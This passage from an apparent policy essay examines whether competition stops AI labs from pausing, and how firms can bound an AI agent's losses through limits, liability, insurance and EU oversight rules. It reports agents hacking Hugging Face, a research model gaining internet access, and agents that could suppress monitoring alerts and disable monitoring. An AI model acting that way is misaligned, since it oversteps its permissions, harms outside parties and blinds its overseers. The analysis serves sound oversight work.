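The laboratories say that competition makes it hard to slow down. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve much less than a joint one. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. A firm in the two-firm game would have reason to say the same.

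In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. In September, OpenAI published figures on how agents were speeding up its research. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

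Such statements can also serve the companies that make them, because a company that blames its rivals can look responsible without giving anything up. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June essay, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, is better evidence. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in it to pause automatically if its safeguards could not match a model's abilities. Under the new version, Anthropic will pause only if it judges that it is leading the race and that the risk is material. A company without rivals would always meet the first condition, so competition can determine whether Anthropic pauses. In *Racing to the Precipice*, caution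 also depends on having a lead.

Competition also limits what outsiders can check, even when the checking delays nothing. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for its study of research at the company, but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but nobody else can see whether the evidence supports them.

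Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked for the effect of competition on ethics work at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He coded company policies, public statements and press reports for five things, including the competitive pressure on each company and whether its ethics staff could influence decisions. All four had visible ethics structures, but when a company was in a hurry, its ethics staff could often advise on a major decision but not change it.

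The study can't show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already been in a public dispute over ethics, so he had no company without rivals to compare them with. He found little visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted it as at risk. He acknowledges that he worked alone and used only public sources, which don't show how the companies made their decisions.

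### When laboratories stopped anyway

OpenAI has paused work on its models more than once. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused for two weeks one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release, and tightened the restrictions on its research systems. From 20 September to 1 October it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Its rivals did not pause at the same time, so competition evidently does not make pausing impossible.

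But both pauses followed a failure. OpenAI restricted its agents only after it found that they could do more than it had intended. That fits the weaker version of the verification view, in which firms delegate first and correct themselves later.

The restrictions may also have set OpenAI back less than they seem to. In August it limited work on its most capable model, Astra, to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips. The restriction was still useful, because OpenAI was worried about Astra specifically. But a company that can move its chips to other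 research loses much less from a pause than one that has to leave them idle.

Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence against the competition view because no accident came first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei revealed the delay in an essay on 30 November. The company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this from a careful firm, except that Anthropic delayed training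 a new model and did not say that it had delegated less to its existing agents.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model for research that makes models more capable. The wait gives the company time to examine a model before relying on its work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI will advance, doubt that Anthropic's six-week training delay will slow progress much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, although the forecasters suspect that this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its research during the delay and can then start the training run with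 better methods. They expect a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic maintained it while AI took over more of the research, they estimate that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

These estimates concern how soon dangerous AI arrives, but a test of competitive pressure depends on how much the delay hurts Anthropic. A product released six weeks late can lose customers even if the underlying research has barely slowed, so Amodei and the forecasters could both be right. Still, if the research loses only a few days, Anthropic has lost little ground in the race to automate research, where the companies expect a lead to last.

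Competition may even have encouraged the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but believes that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He gives no figures, and he has an interest in presenting his company as a good influence. But skilled researchers are scarce and can see more of a laboratory's habits than its customers can, so competition for staff could reward care that customers would not notice.

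## How to keep an agent's authority within what is checked

An online shop that lets an agent pay refunds can be more patient than an AI laboratory because it isn't racing for a lasting lead. It still can't check every refund, but it can limit how much the agent can lose before somebody stops it, usually without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### Limiting the worst loss

The most a faulty agent can lose is roughly the number of actions it can take in an hour, times the largest loss one action can cause, times the number of hours until someone notices the fault and stops it. Suppose the shop's agent can pay 40 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and it takes six hours for someone to notice a fault and stop it. The shop can lose up to 40 × $200 × 6, or $48,000.

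| Change | Calculation | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × $200 × 6 | $48,000 |
| Send refunds above $50 to staff | 40 × $50 × 6 | $12,000 |
| Allow only ten refunds an hour | 10 × $200 × 6 | $12,000 |
| Have someone look at the payouts every hour | 40 × $200 × 1 | $8,000 |
| All three | 10 × $50 × 1 | $500 |

Some of these changes cost the firm much more than others. If most refunds are around $20, sending the large ones to staff creates little work. Limiting the agent to ten refunds an hour means staff must issue the other thirty, or customers wait and perhaps shop elsewhere next time.

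The shop could also have its payment system stop the agent once it has paid out $2,000 in an hour. An agent paying $200 every time would reach that limit after ten refunds, or fifteen minutes. A fault that stayed just below the limit could still lose almost $12,000 in six hours. On a normal day, 40 refunds an hour at $20 each come to $800, so the stop would rarely interrupt normal refunds. It might trigger by mistake during the January returns, and a manager might then raise the limit until it was as useless as Merrill Lynch's limits on orders.

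The formula works only if something outside the agent enforces the numbers. Forty refunds an hour may be only the agent's usual rate, and a faulty agent could pay thousands unless the payment system blocks the forty-first. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

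Firms are most likely to be wrong about how long a fault will go unnoticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED. The attack lasted about two and a half days. If the shop took that long to notice a fault, it could lose $480,000 instead of $48,000. An automatic stop is valuable mainly because it does not depend on anyone noticing the fault.

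### Why a limit reduces the need for checks

By the earlier calculation, the shop needs about 3L/s clean checks before it can safely delegate, where L is its loss per error and s is the $2 it saves per request. If one error can cost it $48,000, it needs 72,000 clean checks, or 360 days of review at 200 a day. If an automatic stop reduces that loss to $2,000, it needs only 3,000, which take 15 days at the same rate.

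Limits do little to stop small, persistent errors. An agent that overpaid every refund by $3, day and night, would cost the shop more than $1 million a year without coming near the hourly limit. But a reviewer would see the error in the first few refunds they read. The shop therefore needs samples to find common errors and limits to contain rare, expensive ones.

A payment limit costs very little and doesn't delay ordinary refunds, so a rival without one gains almost no advantage. Competition is therefore a poor reason to give an agent access to a shop's whole bank account.

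### Where the limit fails

For some actions, the firm cannot say what the largest loss would be. An agent can delete a database or send a customer's bank details to a stranger in a single step, so slowing it down won't help. The firm can remove the agent's permission to do such things, or make them reversible with backups and delays. It can also require a person's approval, but should do so sparingly, because people who see many requests stop reading them.

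The formula also includes only the shop's losses. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps money it owes the customer, and a limit on payouts won't prevent this. The shop would have to audit refusals as well as payments, although it has less reason to.

Copies of an agent tend to make the same mistake at the same time. If the shop runs ten copies and gives each its own limit, it can lose ten times that limit, so it should put the limit on the account they all pay from. A supplier whose agent works for a thousand shops has the same problem on a larger scale. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch before anyone noticed and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of a single faulty item.

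A firm acting alone therefore has good reasons to limit its own losses but weaker reasons to protect outsiders or run slow checks that its rivals skip. Changing these incentives requires something that affects all the rivals at once.

### Making firms pay for harm to others

Liability is the most direct way to address external loss. In the two-firm game, where errors cause damage of 60, both firms check when each must bear more than half of that damage.

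Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the grounds include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that penalties could reach $10,000 per violation. Florida's case concerns ChatGPT's effects on the public, while California's suit of 16 November is about agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

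California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a leading AI company. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged practices, and it wants a judge to order the company to change those practices. Either could matter more than the penalties.

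The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. Many of the others may have harmed nobody, but liability deters less when outsiders don't learn about accidents. A firm that expects only one in three harmful accidents to become known would have to pay triple damages for each known accident to have as much reason to take care as if all of them became known.

There is little evidence yet that these suits make agents safer. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some companies had begun to change their policies and practices in case states investigated them. A suit against one company may therefore influence others, although a new policy does not necessarily improve the product. There is better evidence from the mortgage market, where lenders followed Fannie Mae's and Freddie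 Mac's guidelines more closely after they had to buy back bad loans.

### What Europe's new product rules cover

The EU is about to extend liability without fault to software. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date can bring an older product under the rules.

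The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, the harms that office agents are most likely to cause. If an agent deleted a customer's family photographs, the customer could claim for the cost of restoring them. But a shopper would have to use some other law if the agent wrongly refused them a refund or sent their bank details to a stranger. Companies cannot claim at all, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It does much more for people injured by a driverless car or medical software.

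Most of the pressure falls on agent suppliers rather than the firms that use the agents. But a firm can also count as the manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use or puts its own name on someone else's.

Several provisions make it harder for a company to hide faults. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules give the company a reason to keep records of its tests, though they could also make it wary of writing down doubts that a claimant might later read.

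Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence may succeed if nobody knew how to perform the necessary check. It should fail if the firm forgot the check or skipped it because it was expensive, since the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether the firm looked for it. The directive also makes a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Courts will have to decide how the two rules apply together to AI agents.

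The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, three of the 27 member states had finished, twelve had drafts and five had made no visible progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Countries will also differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Finland excludes and Germany mostly keeps.

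The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in an October debate. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover AI testing and development, so it might apply to accidents like the Hugging Face hack. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is enough.

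Critics of strict liability worry that it will slow the use of machines that do better than people. Suppose that for every thousand decisions, a shop's staff cause customers $900 of harm and an agent causes $600. The law makes the shop pay for all the harm the agent causes, but for harm its staff cause only when they were careless, which is a third of the total. The shop then pays $600 if it uses the agent and $300 if it uses staff, so it may keep using staff even though customers would be better off with the agent. Treating human and machine errors alike would remove this problem, but the directive covers only defective products.

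### What insurers can find out

A liable firm can pay for the harm its agent causes only if it has the money, and insurance can provide that money. Insurance can also reveal an agent's quality, because an insurer has a reason to examine an agent that the firm's customers can't inspect. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, and better controls would lower that to 0.2%. Expected claims would fall from $10,000 a year to $2,000. If the premium falls by as much, a firm that buys these controls for $5,000 a year saves $3,000 a year, whatever its rivals do.

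The insurer must be able to tell the two agents apart. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 1,500 years of cover without a large claim to show that the risk is below 0.2% a year. One shop could never collect that much experience, but an insurer with 1,500 similar customers could in a year. The advantage shrinks if the customers all use the same model, because their agents would share its faults.

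Insurers still have very little experience with AI losses. Until recently, general policies covered many of these losses because nothing in them excluded AI. In January 2026 ISO, the company that drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harm. The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It also applies when a customer fails to recognise AI content from somebody else.

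Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt the standard exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected most kinds of cover to include some version of them. But she said sweeping exclusions make a policy less attractive, so some insurers may charge more instead.

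An insurance exclusion for AI should make a wealthy firm more careful, because the firm then bears its own losses. It has much less effect on a firm that would go bankrupt before paying for the damage, and it leaves that firm's victims with almost no one to collect from. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He described claims so far as very limited. However, Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. Both could be true, because a firm may not claim for a small loss or one that its policy doesn't cover.

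Some companies have started to sell insurance specifically for agents. The start-up AIUC launched in July 2025 with a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 it insured an agent from the voice-software company ElevenLabs against data leaks and financial losses caused by false output. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), based on an interview with AIUC's chief executive, describes a standard with 50 requirements.

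According to a favourable profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join, the insurer AIUC tests an agent's safety, security, privacy and reliability, and reviews the supplier's legal and operational controls. It repeats the technical tests at least every quarter and the certification every year. Safer agents get better terms, and suppliers of risky ones must fix the problems before they can buy cover. This could make careful suppliers easier to recognise, but AIUC has published no results showing whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

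AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. If it certifies agents too easily, it will pay some of the resulting claims, so it has a stronger incentive to be strict than credit-rating agencies had before 2008. But claims may arrive years after the sale, and a start-up that needs customers could be tempted to make its tests too easy in the meantime. A certificate can also go out of date when the supplier changes the model between tests.

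Even an insured firm may have to wait for its money, because the supplier of a faulty agent can blame the customer for setting it up badly while the customer blames the supplier. Good logs help settle such disputes, so insurers have reason to require them.

### What the AI Act will require of people

Liability and insurance work through financial incentives, which may not influence a firm that has overlooked a risk. An oversight duty makes somebody responsible for looking for such risks. It can also keep rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping a costly check, as the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 did for brokers.

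Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

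These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but probably not an agent that pays refunds. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The EU postponed them partly so that companies would have technical standards and guidance before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The extra time may lead to better checks, but until the duties apply, a careful firm can still lose business to one that has not started preparing.

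Nobody knows yet whether the oversight duty works. The closest evidence comes from trading, where a rule required a check that slowed every broker's orders, and trading costs fell. But Merrill Lynch had limits that satisfied the rule on paper and stopped almost nothing. An oversight duty could fail in the same way if a firm gives one employee a stop button but expects them to approve ten thousand decisions a day.

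Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the kind of test that Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI laboratories. A lender would plant applications with known errors among the real ones and report how many its overseers caught. If the overseers missed most of them, the lender would have to improve the check or give the machine less authority. Such a test would fit the AI Act's requirement that oversight be effective, though the Act doesn't spell it out.

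Oversight costs small firms more per decision. Suppose a competent overseer costs $50,000 a year. A bank that makes a million decisions a year pays 5 cents for each, while a lender that makes 10,000 pays $5, which may be more than the software saves. Small lenders could share an overseer or buy the service from a specialist. If neither is practical, some will keep making decisions by hand, and their customers may be worse off. The American car lender's software, for instance, made better loans than its underwriters did. An overseer who often overruled that software could have made the lender's decisions worse, so regulators also need to know how often overseers are right when they overrule the software.
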